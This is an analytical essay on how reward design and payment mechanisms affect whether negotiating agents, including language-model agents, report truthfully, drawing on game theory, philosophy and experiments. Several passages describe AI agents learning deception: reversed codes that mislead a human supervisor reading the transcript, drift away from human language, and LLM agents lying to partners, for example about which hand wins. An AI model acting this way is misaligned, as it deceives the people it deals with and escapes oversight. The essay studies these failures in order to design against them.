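Now suppose both sides receive the joint total, so that neither has any reason to mislead the other. Cases 1 and 2 are equally likely. The agent tells the partner which item it values most, and the partner then chooses the division. In case 1 the agent should get only the hat, for a total of 14. In case 2 it should get the book and the hat, for a total of 13. At least three arrangements are stable, meaning that neither side can raise the total by changing only its own behaviour.

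| Arrangement | Agent names in case 1 | Agent names in case 2 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | Hat (true) | Book (true) | 13.5 |
| Reversed code | Book (false) | Hat (false) | 13.5 |
| Ignored messages | Either item at random | Either item at random | 13 |

In the reversed code, the partner takes "book" to mean the hat and "hat" to mean the book. If the agent switched to telling the truth, the partner would misunderstand it, and the total would fall by one point in either case. When the partner ignores messages, nothing the agent says can change the division. The partner has no reason to start listening, because the messages do not depend on the agent's values.

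Every statement in the reversed code is a lie by Sobel's definition if the words keep their ordinary meaning outside the game. The partner is not deceived, because it ends up with true beliefs. But a supervisor who read the conversation as plain English would think the agent wanted the opposite of what it did.

The philosopher David Lewis treated plain speech as one of many workable conventions. His abstract of *Convention* (1969), reprinted in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, compares conventions to driving on the right. Each driver does it to match the others, and everyone would be just as well off driving on the left. A language, on this account, is a convention of being truthful under one assignment of meanings. Shared interests give people a reason to follow the existing convention, but they do not determine which one that is.

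### Could perfect utilitarians believe each other?

An agent rewarded for the joint total is a two-party version of an act-utilitarian, someone who always does whatever will have the best consequences overall. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that in a society of rational, well-informed act-utilitarians who all knew this about each other, nobody would have a reason to tell the truth or to expect it from others.

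In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, Piper presents the argument as a circle. Suppose two utilitarians will do good only if they press the same button. One has pressed red and can send the other a message. Saying "red" has the best consequences only if the listener expects the truth, and the listener should expect the truth only if the speaker has reason to tell it. But the speaker has reason to tell it only if the listener expects it, so their reasoning has no starting point. Hodgson argued the same about keeping promises, and Piper extends the argument to any other act whose value depends partly on meeting someone's expectations.

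Hodgson's book also contained a simpler coordination game, which Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo, according to Sugden. Two players with identical interests each choose High or Low. They do well if both choose High, less well if both choose Low, and get nothing if they differ. High is the best choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it too, even though it seems the obvious choice.

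David Lewis answered Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson's mistake is to assume tacitly that the utilitarians can reason only from the facts in his description of them. Real speakers know much more than that. If the listener also knows that people have generally said "red" when they meant red, the listener has a reason to believe the message, and that belief gives the speaker a reason to be truthful.

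Piper objects that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. A precedent for telling the truth can exist only if truth-telling was already possible among these people, which is the point in dispute. Piper also argues that they could not keep the habits of an earlier, less utilitarian society, because utilitarians would follow an old habit only where it still had the best consequences. Whether it did would again depend on what others expected.

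For trained agents, the answer to this dispute depends on where training begins. Hodgson is right that the payoffs alone do not favour plain speech, since the reversed code earns just as much. But an agent built on a language model, unlike one that starts with meaningless symbols, has already learned from an enormous record of people using words in their ordinary sense. That record gives it the kind of precedent David Lewis had in mind, whether or not perfect utilitarians could have created one themselves.

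### From arbitrary symbols to language models

In a 2018 experiment, Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents to negotiate using symbols that initially had no meaning. They trained the pairs from 20 random starting points, using 500,000 batches of 128 games, and tested them on games not used in training. They set a random limit of 4 to 10 turns for each negotiation so that the first mover could not hold out and make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the end. Either agent could finish sooner by accepting the other's latest proposal.

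The symbol channel did not help agents rewarded for their own score. Agents rewarded for the joint total reached 95% of the possible joint score without it and 99% with it. They also took on roles that nobody had programmed. In effect, the second mover reported its values and the first mover worked out the division. The classifier recovered the second mover's values 81% of the time, but the first mover's only 26% of the time, barely above chance.

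Cao and colleagues measured success and how much the symbols revealed, but not honesty. They also found that the codes were arbitrary when they trained a single first mover with a community of partners. In the one such community that developed a working language, different partners used pairs of symbols in almost unrelated ways, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.27.

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, survey similar results and conclude that agents with a shared reward develop a code that is sufficient for the task, but not necessarily anything more. In one game, a sender had to tell a receiver which of two photographs was the target. After training on pictures of about 500 kinds of object, the agents did nearly as well on pairs of random noise, so their symbols apparently described low-level visual differences rather than objects.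 A high joint score is therefore weak evidence of what the messages mean. Even informative messages do not prove that the agents are communicating, because the receiver may be ignoring them.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) ran the closest test of honesty with language models in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They used the game of books, hats and balls, with partner weights of 0, 1 and −1. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games with each other, and the researchers then trained the model further on the conversations that scored above average.

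With the joint total as the reward, the average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 out of a possible 15. With human partners it rose from 4.6 to 11.6. The models often told each other the exact points they assigned to each item. Another model, GPT-4, checked each message for lies about the speaker's values, proposals for impossible divisions, and contradictions of what the two sides had agreed. The share of messages with any of these faults fell from 24% to 4%.

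But it fell just as far, from 27% to 6%, in models rewarded only for their own score, so rewarding the joint total cannot explain the improvement. Liao and colleagues say scores rose mostly because the models followed the rules better and invented fewer items, and so finished more games. Before training, copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games. Many of the early "lies" may have been mistakes of the same kind, and the combined measure does not separate lies from mistakes. The models were also too weak at bargaining to show what a skilled negotiator would learn from either reward.

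An agent that starts with human language may not keep to it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had learned human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at a task, though they could still use each other's messages. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes checking for this problem by testing the agents on the same events, approving only the terms they apply in nearly the same way, and retesting them later in case meanings have shifted. Restricting fine-tuned language models to approved terms reduced disagreement by 51%. The check could expose a reversed code if it compared the agents' usage with people's. Otherwise, two agents that had reversed the same words would pass.

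Training on shared rewards has since spread to larger systems. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains a language model to negotiate towards a collective objective with a frozen copy of itself that has a different persona. A failed negotiation earns no reward. Outside negotiation, *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team on one collective reward without estimating who contributed what. *s³* (2026) also compares whole-team results, and its agents talk to each other in ordinary language. In all three, the agents train alongside others that pursue the same objective.

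A negotiation agent cannot count on meeting a partner that is also rewarded for the joint total. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, trained on its own economic gain, that captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent trained on the joint total against a selfish one.

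In their game, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten between them, the coins are split in proportion to their claims. The hands and claims become public before the next round. To maximise the joint total, the players must tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to the winner.

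| Pairing | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Two agents trained on the joint total | 49.9 each |
| Two agents trained on their own score | 27.5 each |
| Joint total against own score | 17.5 against 50.6 |

Some of the loss in the last row comes from the reward. Against a partner that always claims all ten coins, the joint total is highest if the agent claims everything when it has the winning hand and nothing when it does not. An agent that did this perfectly would average 25 points to the partner's 52.5, and the trained agents did worse than that.

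The selfish agents mostly won without lying. In games against their own copies, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway. Some learned to lie while training against a fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent favour its partner's gains when its own recent results have been good and oppose them when they have been bad. These agents cooperated with each other, scoring 41.6 points each. Against selfish agents, they scored 26.2 points and limited their opponents to 30.0. They gave up part of the joint total to avoid being exploited. Two of the eight training runs, however, ended in greedy play.

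## Which fairness rewards and payment rules make truthful reporting optimal?

An agent rewarded for the joint total has no reason to lie to an honest partner, but its reward does not depend on how the points are split. A designer might therefore prefer a reward that also depends on how even the split is. In the running example, every such reward gives the agent a reason to lie in at least one of the two cases, even when the partner is honest.

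### Lying to even out the scores

The fair reward is the agent's own score minus 0.75 points for every point of difference between the two scores. In case 1, the agent's true values for the book, hat and ball are 4, 6 and 0, and the partner's are 5, 2 and 3. If the agent reports 2, 4 and 4, it still wins the hat but also outbids the partner for the ball, which the agent doesn't value. The agent's score stays at 6 while the partner's falls from 8 to 5, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1 and the agent's fair reward rises from 4.5 to 5.25.

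| Case | Agent states | Agent's score | Partner's score | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 0 (true) | 6 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6, 4, 0 | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 0 (true) | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 9, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |

In case 2, the agent is ahead and gains by understating the hat's value so that the partner wins the hat. This lie helps the partner, whereas the grab for the ball in case 1 helps nobody.

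Changing the size of the penalty does not make honesty optimal in case 1. With a penalty of k per point, honesty earns 6 − 2k and taking the ball earns 6 − k, which is higher for every positive k. Removing the penalty for being behind makes honesty optimal in case 1, where it then earns 6. But this changes nothing in case 2, because the agent is ahead whichever statement it makes.

Rewarding the agent for the product of the two scores, or for the lower of the two, never rewards it for hurting its partner. In case 1, honesty maximizes both measures, with a product of 48 and a lower score of 6. In case 2, however, lying raises both. Honesty gives the agent 10 and the partner 3, for a product of 30. If the agent pretends to have case 1's values of 4, 6, 0, the partner wins the book and the scores become 4 and 8, which raises the product to 32 and the lower score to 4. An agent rewarded for the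 lower score would do even better by giving away the hat, which would raise that score to 5, as the last row of the table shows.

The agent gains from these lies because the deal rule maximises the stated total, while the agent's reward favours an even split. The agent can influence the division only through the values it states. If the rule instead chose the division with the highest stated product, an agent rewarded for the true product could do no better than report honestly when its partner is honest. The proof is the same as for the joint total, with the product in place of the sum. It works for any measure, provided that the rule maximises the stated version and the agent is rewarded for the true version.

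Matching the rule and the reward secures honesty, but not necessarily a good deal. In case 1, a rule that maximised the agent's fair reward would give the agent the worthless ball without it having to lie, and the partner would still lose 3 points. Another option is to let the agent propose divisions as well as state values. An agent that wanted the partner to have the book could then offer it openly.

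### What the fair reward did in practice

The agents that Chawla and colleagues trained on the fair reward in 2023 could make such offers. The researchers wanted to stop people from walking away from negotiations. Nearly 80% of the human conversations in their training data ended in a deal, so a network that imitated those conversations was very agreeable, and in one dialogue it accepted a deal worth nothing to it. An agent that practised against this network could earn high scores without learning to compromise.

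Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, all small recurrent networks, one for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people. In the scores below, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Person's score | Agent's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% |
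| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5% |
| Own score | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Own score | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Own score | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% |

People scored 5.73 points on average against fair agents and 5.16 against selfish ones. Selfish agents bargained harder and averaged 6.79 points when they reached a deal, compared with 6.28 for fair agents. Failed negotiations offset this gain, so the agents' overall scores did not differ significantly.

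The highest joint score came from an agent that was rewarded only for its own points but had practised against a selfish partner. If a practice conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got zero, so this agent had learned to give way. The other two selfish agents tended to exploit the fair agents when paired with them.

Chawla and colleagues measured scores, failed negotiations, people's satisfaction, and how much people liked the agent. The fair reward made deals more likely and left people more satisfied. The experiment provides no evidence that it made the agents more honest, because the researchers did not measure whether the agents' statements were true.

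### People who lie to avoid falling behind

Some people seem to lie for the reason the fair reward creates in case 1. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2025), 204 participants in Siena, Italy, played 40 rounds of a game about a black or white object. Each player also had a colour, and could use the object if its colour matched theirs. The sender knew all the colours and told the receiver, truthfully or not, what colour the object was. The receiver, who knew only their own colour, then made a high, medium or low bid.

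A sender who could not use the object earned 20 points whatever the receiver did. If the receiver could not use it either, the receiver earned 100 points from a low bid and 20 from a high one. A receiver who believed a truthful sender therefore finished 80 points ahead. By lying, the sender could prompt a high bid and remove that lead without earning any less.

Senders with nothing at stake lied in 32% of rounds when the receiver could not use the object and 36% when the receiver could. Some of these lies were probably careless, since senders also lied in 17% of rounds in which the truth would have benefited both players. But Cabrales and colleagues separately tested participants for envy, for instance by asking whether they preferred 2 euros each or 2 for themselves and 4 for someone else. In the second half of the game, envious senders with nothing at stake were 13 to 14 percentage points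 less likely to tell the truth than others.

The payoff gap cannot be the whole explanation. In another version, with 36 new participants, the sender could never use the object, but the payoffs were otherwise the same. Senders told the truth significantly more often in this version. The possibility of a conflict in other rounds apparently encouraged lying even in rounds without one. Cabrales and colleagues note that senders could use rounds in which they had nothing at stake to influence how much receivers trusted them.

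An agent trained on the fair reward would have a strong motive to lie in this game. If neither side could use the object, telling the truth and being believed would give the agent a reward of 20 − 0.75 × 80 = −40, while a successful lie would give it 20. Many of the human senders were also averse to lying, which the formula does not include.

### Paying for the partner's stated value

Economists usually try to secure honesty with payments. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a company whose head makes decisions using reports from division managers. If managers care only about their own division's profit, they may gain by reporting falsely. The head could give each manager a salary plus a share of the company's total profit, which is the joint total in this setting. But one manager's poor decision then reduces everyone's pay.

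Groves found payments that make honest reporting optimal even when the head knows only what the managers report. In the running example, the agent keeps its own score and also receives a payment equal to the partner's stated value for the items the partner gets.

The joint-total proof still works when the partner's stated score replaces its true one. The agent now wants the division that maximizes the sum of its own true score and the partner's stated score, and the deal rule picks that division if the agent is honest. Honesty is therefore optimal whatever the partner says. Suppose that in case 2 the partner bluffs by claiming 7, 0, 3.

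| Agent states | Agent's own score | Payment | Own score plus payment | True joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 (true) | 4 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 13 |

An agent rewarded for the joint total would respond to the bluff by lying, but an agent that receives the Groves payment stays honest. A payment in real money also compensates the agent's owner for losing the book. If the payment is only a number in a training program, the agent will be just as honest, but its owner ends up with 4 points instead of 10.

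### Who funds the payment?

The agent's reward in training is just a number, so nobody has to fund it. Groves makes a similar point about companies, where compensation can be a "success indicator" and need not add up to any fixed share of profit. However, rewarding the agent this way does not make the partner honest. If the designer does not control the partner's reward, the partner needs a real payment. In case 1, the agent would receive 8 and the partner 6, so the payments would total 14, as much as the whole deal is worth.

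The designer can reduce this cost by subtracting an amount from each party's payment. A party's incentives stay the same as long as its own statement doesn't affect the amount subtracted. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes the usual choice, in which each party pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

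In case 1 the partner would get all three items, worth 10, if the agent were absent. It gets 8, so the agent pays 2. By the same reasoning the partner pays 4. Each side is left with 4 points, and whoever runs the procedure collects 6. In case 2 the agent pays 7, the partner pays nothing, and each side is left with 3. No subsidy is needed, but the two sides lose a large part of the deal's value. Returning the money to them can restore the incentive to lie, because their statements determine how much there is to return.

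Both sides can accept these charges because nobody owned the items beforehand and both get nothing if the negotiation fails. But a seller already owns the goods, and Ng and colleagues show that the same charges for losses would make the seller pay even to keep them. If nobody pays when there is no sale, the Groves formula requires the buyer to pay the seller's stated value and the seller to receive the buyer's stated value. For goods worth 4 to the seller and 7 to the buyer, the buyer would pay 4 and the seller would receive 7. An outsider would have to add the remaining 3, which is the entire gain from the trade.

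### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

A better payment rule cannot generally solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that four things cannot all hold when one person sells one object to another:

- both sides do best by telling the truth, at least if the other is truthful;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more;
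- each side, knowing its own value, expects to do no worse than if it had refused to take part;
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

The proof assumes that each side's value is private, independent of the other's, and could lie anywhere in a range, and that the two ranges overlap. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, the smallest subsidy that makes the other three possible is a sixth of a dollar on average, which equals the average gain from trade.

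Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents, and it captures 84% of the potential gain. A simple bargaining game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. But neither side generally names its true value. A seller who values the object at 30 cents asks for 45, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48, so they trade at about 47. If the buyer instead values it at 50 cents, he offers only 42 and there is no sale, even though both sides could have gained from one.

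A coordinator could ask both sides for their true values and calculate these prices for them. Each side would then do best by being honest if the other was honest, but the same sales would fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite also credit Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet with showing earlier that truthful and efficient procedures need no subsidy if participation is compulsory. However, some people may then expect to do worse than if they had not traded.

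The limit does not apply to every negotiation. In the 2026 rice-haggling experiment, the seller's minimum was never above $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was never below it. A fixed price of $2.10 would have produced a deal every time, and neither side would have had a reason to state its minimum or maximum, truthfully or not.

A fixed price gives people no reason to lie because it doesn't depend on what they say, and in some negotiations the outcome has to ignore what they say. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study cases where both sides know that some agreement is better than none, but each is unsure how well the other would do without a deal. In their example, two people must decide who gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If both are known to prefer a coin toss to failure, a procedure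 that treats them alike and always reaches agreement must give them equal chances of getting the dollar, however much either claims to dislike the risk.

More generally, van Damme and Lang prove that if such a procedure is truthful and always efficient, neither side's expected result can depend on its alternatives to a deal. Their proof covers several kinds of cases, including those where the two sides' alternatives are independent. A negotiator therefore could not improve its terms by mentioning a rival offer, even a real one. This contradicts the common advice that a better alternative strengthens a negotiator's position.

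Whether trade in two different assets can be truthful, efficient and unsubsidised depends on who owns them. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that such trade is possible if the assets are worth more together than apart and each side owns one, but impossible if one side owns both. When each side owns one, each may value completing the pair more than the other values keeping a single asset. For assets that are worth less together than apart, such as patents on overlapping technologies, such trade is possible only if one side owns both.

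### Adding altruism to the payment

The Groves payment makes honesty optimal for an agent that cares only about its own score and the payment. If a designer adds the payment to a reward that already gives the partner's score a weight of 0.5, and the partner is honest, each point for the partner counts 1.5 times as much as a point for the agent, because the weight contributes 0.5 and the payment contributes 1. In case 2, this makes a lie worthwhile.

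| Agent states | Own score | Half the partner's score | Payment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 (true) | 10 | 1.5 | 3 | 14.5 |
| 4, 6, 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The lie gives the book to the partner, although the agent values it more. Together, the two measures therefore encourage an altruistic lie, even though each discourages selfish lies on its own. The designer could correct this by halving the payment, which would bring the total weight back to 1. But the partner's true score would then make up half of that weight, so honesty would again be guaranteed only with an honest partner. The designer would also need to know how altruistic the agent is.

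Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, ask which procedures keep truthful reporting optimal when the designer does not know what the parties want besides a good result for themselves. They assume that these other aims matter only when a party's own result is unaffected. For example, a broker who represents two bidders must get the best result for each, but when several bids are equally good for one client, the broker may choose among them based on how they affect the other.

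In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, truthful bidding is optimal for selfish bidders. This can fail even if bidders want to help each other only when it costs them nothing. Suppose two such bidders value an item at 7 and 5. The second bidder can't profitably win, so it bids zero, and the first gets the item free instead of paying 5.

The Groves payments in case 1 have the same weakness. If the partner states 6, 0, 4 instead of its true 5, 2, 3, the division and its own payment stay the same, but the agent's payment rises from 8 to 10. The agent can likewise raise the partner's payment from 6 to 10 by stating 0, 10, 0. Together they collect 20 instead of 14. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk Mathes found in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* that Groves payments led to stable collusion among participants, which raised the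 cost of compensating them.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a procedure withstands every hidden aim of this kind only if honesty is optimal for selfish parties and no party can change another's result or payment without also changing their own. They call a procedure with the second property "nonbossy". For a single item that bidders are free to decline, the only non-random procedures that meet both conditions offer it to one bidder after another at preset prices.

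This protection makes some deals worse. If the first bidder values the item at 5 and the price is 4, that bidder buys it even if the next bidder values it at 7. Adding a little randomness can avoid most of this loss. If every change in a bid slightly changes the bidder's own chance of winning, any false bid lowers that bidder's own expected gain, and the randomness can be small enough to leave most results unchanged.

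Neither version would reliably restrain an agent with a partner weight of 0.5, because such an agent will give up some of its own score to help its partner. It would turn down an item priced one point below its own valuation if it expected the next bidder to gain more than two points. But with preset prices, it could do this by refusing the offer, without misstating its value.

### Altruistic and moral agents

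The Groves payment does work for the bidders that Dobzinski and Oren call moral, who lie only if they gain more than α times what the others lose. No lie can increase the sum of the agent's own score and the payment, so a moral agent stays honest whatever α is. If α = 1 and the partner is honest, the agent stays honest even without the payment. A lie that gained the agent more than the partner lost would have to raise the joint total, and honesty already produces the highest total available. But if the partner bluffs in case 2, the agent gains 6 points by lying and the partner loses 5, so without the payment the moral agent lies too.

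To reward moral behaviour, a designer would have to compare each result with the one an honest statement would have produced. No formula based only on the final scores can do this, but a simulation can because it contains both sides' true values.

The table summarises the agent's incentives in the running example. The two middle columns assume an honest partner. Where lying increases the agent's reward, they show the reward for the best lie against the reward for honesty. The last column gives a condition that guarantees honesty for any values.

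| Agent's reward | Case 1 | Case 2 | Honesty is guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Lie pays (10 against 6) | Honesty is best | No guarantee with this deal rule |
| Own score + 0.5 × partner's score | Lie pays (11.5 against 10) | Honesty is best | No guarantee with this deal rule |
| Joint total | Honesty is best | Honesty is best | The partner is honest and the rule maximises the stated total |
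| Fair reward, k = 0.75 | Lie pays (5.25 against 4.5) | Lie pays (5.25 against 4.75) | The partner is honest and the rule maximises the stated fair reward |
| Product | Honesty is best | Lie pays (32 against 30) | The partner is honest and the rule maximises the stated product |
| Lower score | Honesty is best | Lie pays (5 against 3) | The partner is honest and the rule maximises the stated lower score |
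| Own score + Groves payment | Honesty is best | Honesty is best | The rule maximises the stated total, even if the partner lies |
| Own score + 0.5 × partner's score + Groves payment | Honesty is best | Lie pays (16 against 14.5) | No guarantee with this deal rule |
| Own score, moral agent with α = 1 | Honesty is best | Honesty is best | The partner is honest and the rule maximises the stated total |

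## Can an agent that wants only its partner's good gain from lying to it?

Nearly every reward considered so far leaves the agent some interest in its own score. A designer could instead reward the agent only for how well its partner does. The agent would then gain nothing by exploiting its partner, but it could still have reason to lie to the partner if it expects the false belief to help them. Such a lie is paternalistic if it rests on the liar's own judgement of what is good for the person they deceive.

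A paternalistic lie can come about in three ways, and Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* discusses an example of each. The liar may disagree with the other person about what is good for them, as when a woman lies to keep her roommate from going back to an ex she disapproves of. The other person may be about to choose badly by their own standards, through ignorance or in a bad moment. For example, a husband who fears that his wife might attempt suicide tells her there are no sleeping pills in the house. Or the belief itself may please or hurt the person, whatever they do next, as when police officers tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although his death was slow and painful.

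### The offer that is supposedly gone

Suppose the partner can choose between two offers, X and Y. It values X at 6 and Y at 5, so it will take X. The agent thinks X is really worth only 3. If the agent falsely says that X is gone, the partner will take Y.

Let q be the chance that the agent is wrong and X is worth 6. By the agent's estimate, X is worth 6q + 3(1 − q) on average, or 3 + 3q, while Y is worth 5 either way. The lie raises the partner's expected welfare when 3 + 3q is less than 5, or when q is less than two thirds. An agent that thinks it is probably wrong may still lie, because the partner gains 2 points from the lie if the agent is right and loses only 1 if it is wrong.

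Whether the agent has a reason to lie depends on how the reward measures the partner's welfare. If the designer uses the partner's own value of 6, lying lowers the reward by a point, so the agent has no reason to do it. The agent may have a reason to lie if the designer instead uses the agent's estimate or a later measure, such as how content the partner is after a month.

The agent could instead tell the partner what it thinks of X. If the partner believes the agent is right with probability p, the partner values X at 6 − 3p and switches to Y when p is above one third. The agent wants the partner to switch when the agent's own confidence, 1 − q, is above one third. Honest advice therefore works as well as the lie if the partner trusts the agent's judgement as much as the agent does. The lie achieves more than honest advice only when the agent's confidence is above one third and the partner's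 confidence in the agent is below one third.

Advice can also do better than the lie. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that X has a hidden defect, and the partner could check if warned. The partner would then take Y if the defect was real and X if not, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4 points. The lie yields 5, because it keeps the partner from using what it knows or could find out.

Advice fails when the partner already knows all the facts but weighs them differently, but then the lie benefits the partner only by the agent's standard. Advice may also fail when the partner agrees with it but cannot trust itself to follow it, as with the sleeping pills.

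### An adviser who cares about hopes and fears

Advice is no substitute at all if the truth is what hurts. Kőszegi (2006), in *Emotional Agency*, modelled an adviser, for instance a doctor, who knows how serious a patient's condition is. She recommends one of two treatments and the patient decides. The patient's utility is

w × the outcome the patient expects + (1 − w) × the actual outcome,

where w is the weight of hopes and fears. The doctor wants to maximise exactly the same sum. The patient knows this and draws the correct conclusions from what she says, but she cannot prove her diagnosis.

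Kőszegi lets the patient's condition vary continuously, but a simpler version with three equally likely conditions shows the mechanism. Palliative care relieves symptoms without attempting a cure.

| Condition | Outcome of aggressive treatment | Outcome of palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 5 |
| Middling | 4 | 5 |
| Bad | −9 | 0 |

The doctor should recommend aggressive treatment only if the condition is good. If patients believe she does this, those who hear "aggressive" expect 10, and those who hear "palliative" expect 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. Now let w be 0.5 and consider a patient in middling condition. Honestly recommending palliative treatment gives this patient 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.75. Recommending aggressive treatment gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Aggressive treatment is slightly worse for this patient, but recommending it makes the patient much more hopeful, so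 the doctor recommends it.

Patients who understand this will take "aggressive" to mean good or middling, and expect 7. They will take "palliative" to mean bad, and expect 0. The doctor still prefers to recommend aggressive treatment to a middling patient, which yields 5.5 instead of 2.5. She recommends palliative care only in bad cases, where aggressive treatment would do too much damage.

| | Average expectation | Average outcome |
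|---|---|---|
| A rule binds the doctor to the better treatment | 5 | 5 |
| The doctor is free, and patients understand her motives | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| The doctor is free, and patients take her at her word | 7.5 | 4.67 |

Patients who reason correctly cannot be too hopeful on average. The doctor's distortion makes patients in good condition less hopeful and those in middling condition more hopeful, and it makes the treatment worse. Because she tries to maximise the patient's utility case by case, average hopes and average outcomes both fall. She and the patient would both have been better off if a rule had bound her in advance.

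The advice gets worse as the weight on feelings, w, increases. In the three-condition version, the doctor starts to distort the advice once w is above about an eighth. In Kőszegi's continuous version, any positive weight leads to distortion, because some patients are so close to the borderline that the wrong treatment barely harms them. *I Like the Food You Made!* reports a similar pattern in everyday life, where people give overly positive feedback mostly to those who want to excel and who handle failure badly.

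The distortion becomes small if mistakes are very harmful, and it disappears if the listener can't learn anything from the recommendation about how well off they are. An agent advising on which of two delivery dates to choose would have no reason to distort its advice. But advising someone to accept a low offer for their house implies that the house is worth little, which gives a kind agent a reason to recommend holding out.

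Even distorted advice leaves the patient at least as well off as always choosing the same treatment, since otherwise the patient would ignore it. This protection disappears when the adviser makes the decision herself. Kőszegi's example is an army commander who must choose whether to defend a city. Commanders who are confident of winning will fight, so a withdrawal signals weakness and damages morale. Commanders therefore also fight in most cases where they should withdraw, and soldiers guess that they are doing it to protect morale. The army might do better by always giving up the city, whatever the commander knows.

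### Pretending not to know

Kőszegi also considers an adviser who can prove what she knows, perhaps with a test result, but cannot prove that she knows nothing. If patients are certain that she has the result, she reveals it whether it is good or bad. She would always want to share the best news, so patients would take silence to mean worse news. That gives her a reason to share the next-best news too, and so on down the scale.

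A kind doctor can end up telling patients more than they want to know. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, describe an earlier model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy in which some patients would rather not know how risky their operation is. The doctor would like to say nothing to them, but she could not resist passing on good news. Patients would therefore take her silence as bad news and be frightened, so she ends up telling all of them the risk.

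An adviser who is sometimes uninformed can hide bad news by pretending to have no news. Suppose a patient's outcome will be 10, 5 or 0 with equal probability, no treatment can change it, and the doctor learns it half the time. She reveals a 10 or a 5 and hides a 0, so a patient who hears nothing expects 3.75. If she revealed the 0s too, those patients would expect 0, and patients whose doctor has no news would expect 5. Hiding the 0s therefore gives each patient in the first group 3.75 points of hope and takes 1.25 from each in the second, which is three times as large, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

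When the patient must also choose a treatment, the doctor may reveal good news and very bad news but hide moderately bad news. She speaks up if not knowing would lead the patient to a disastrous choice, and stays quiet if it would lead only to a slightly worse one. When her silence leads to the wrong treatment, average hopes and outcomes both fall.

### Do expected lies stop working?

A caring agent can keep telling well-meant lies even when its partner knows about them. In Kőszegi's model, patients expect the doctor's recommendations to be distorted, and the doctor still distorts them. The patients' suspicion removes the average benefit but hardly weakens the doctor's motive. In the three-condition version, recommending aggressive treatment to a middling patient gains 3.25 points if patients are trusting and 3 if they are suspicious. Once patients take "palliative" to mean "bad", an honest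 recommendation of palliative treatment hurts them more than it did before.

In the two-offer example, a lie can also work on a partner that expects it. The partner could respond to "X is gone" by insisting on X. But suppose that if X really is gone, insisting on it would lose Y too. Then insisting is worthwhile only if the partner thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that the claim is false.

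Reputation might keep the agent honest, as a binding rule does, by making it consider how a lie would affect its partners' trust later. Kőszegi's model covers a single meeting, so it leaves this question open. Reputation would require that partners can later check the advice against the facts, and that the agent's reward includes their future results. A partner may discover that X was still on sale, but a patient would find it much harder to discover that a milder treatment would have been slightly better.

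Some evidence suggests that a visible record helps. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents playing a sustainability game declared their intentions, and some used these declarations to manipulate their neighbours. Reputation mechanisms made the lies less effective by letting agents take past actions into account. However, those lies were strategic, and the neighbours had good reason to want them exposed.

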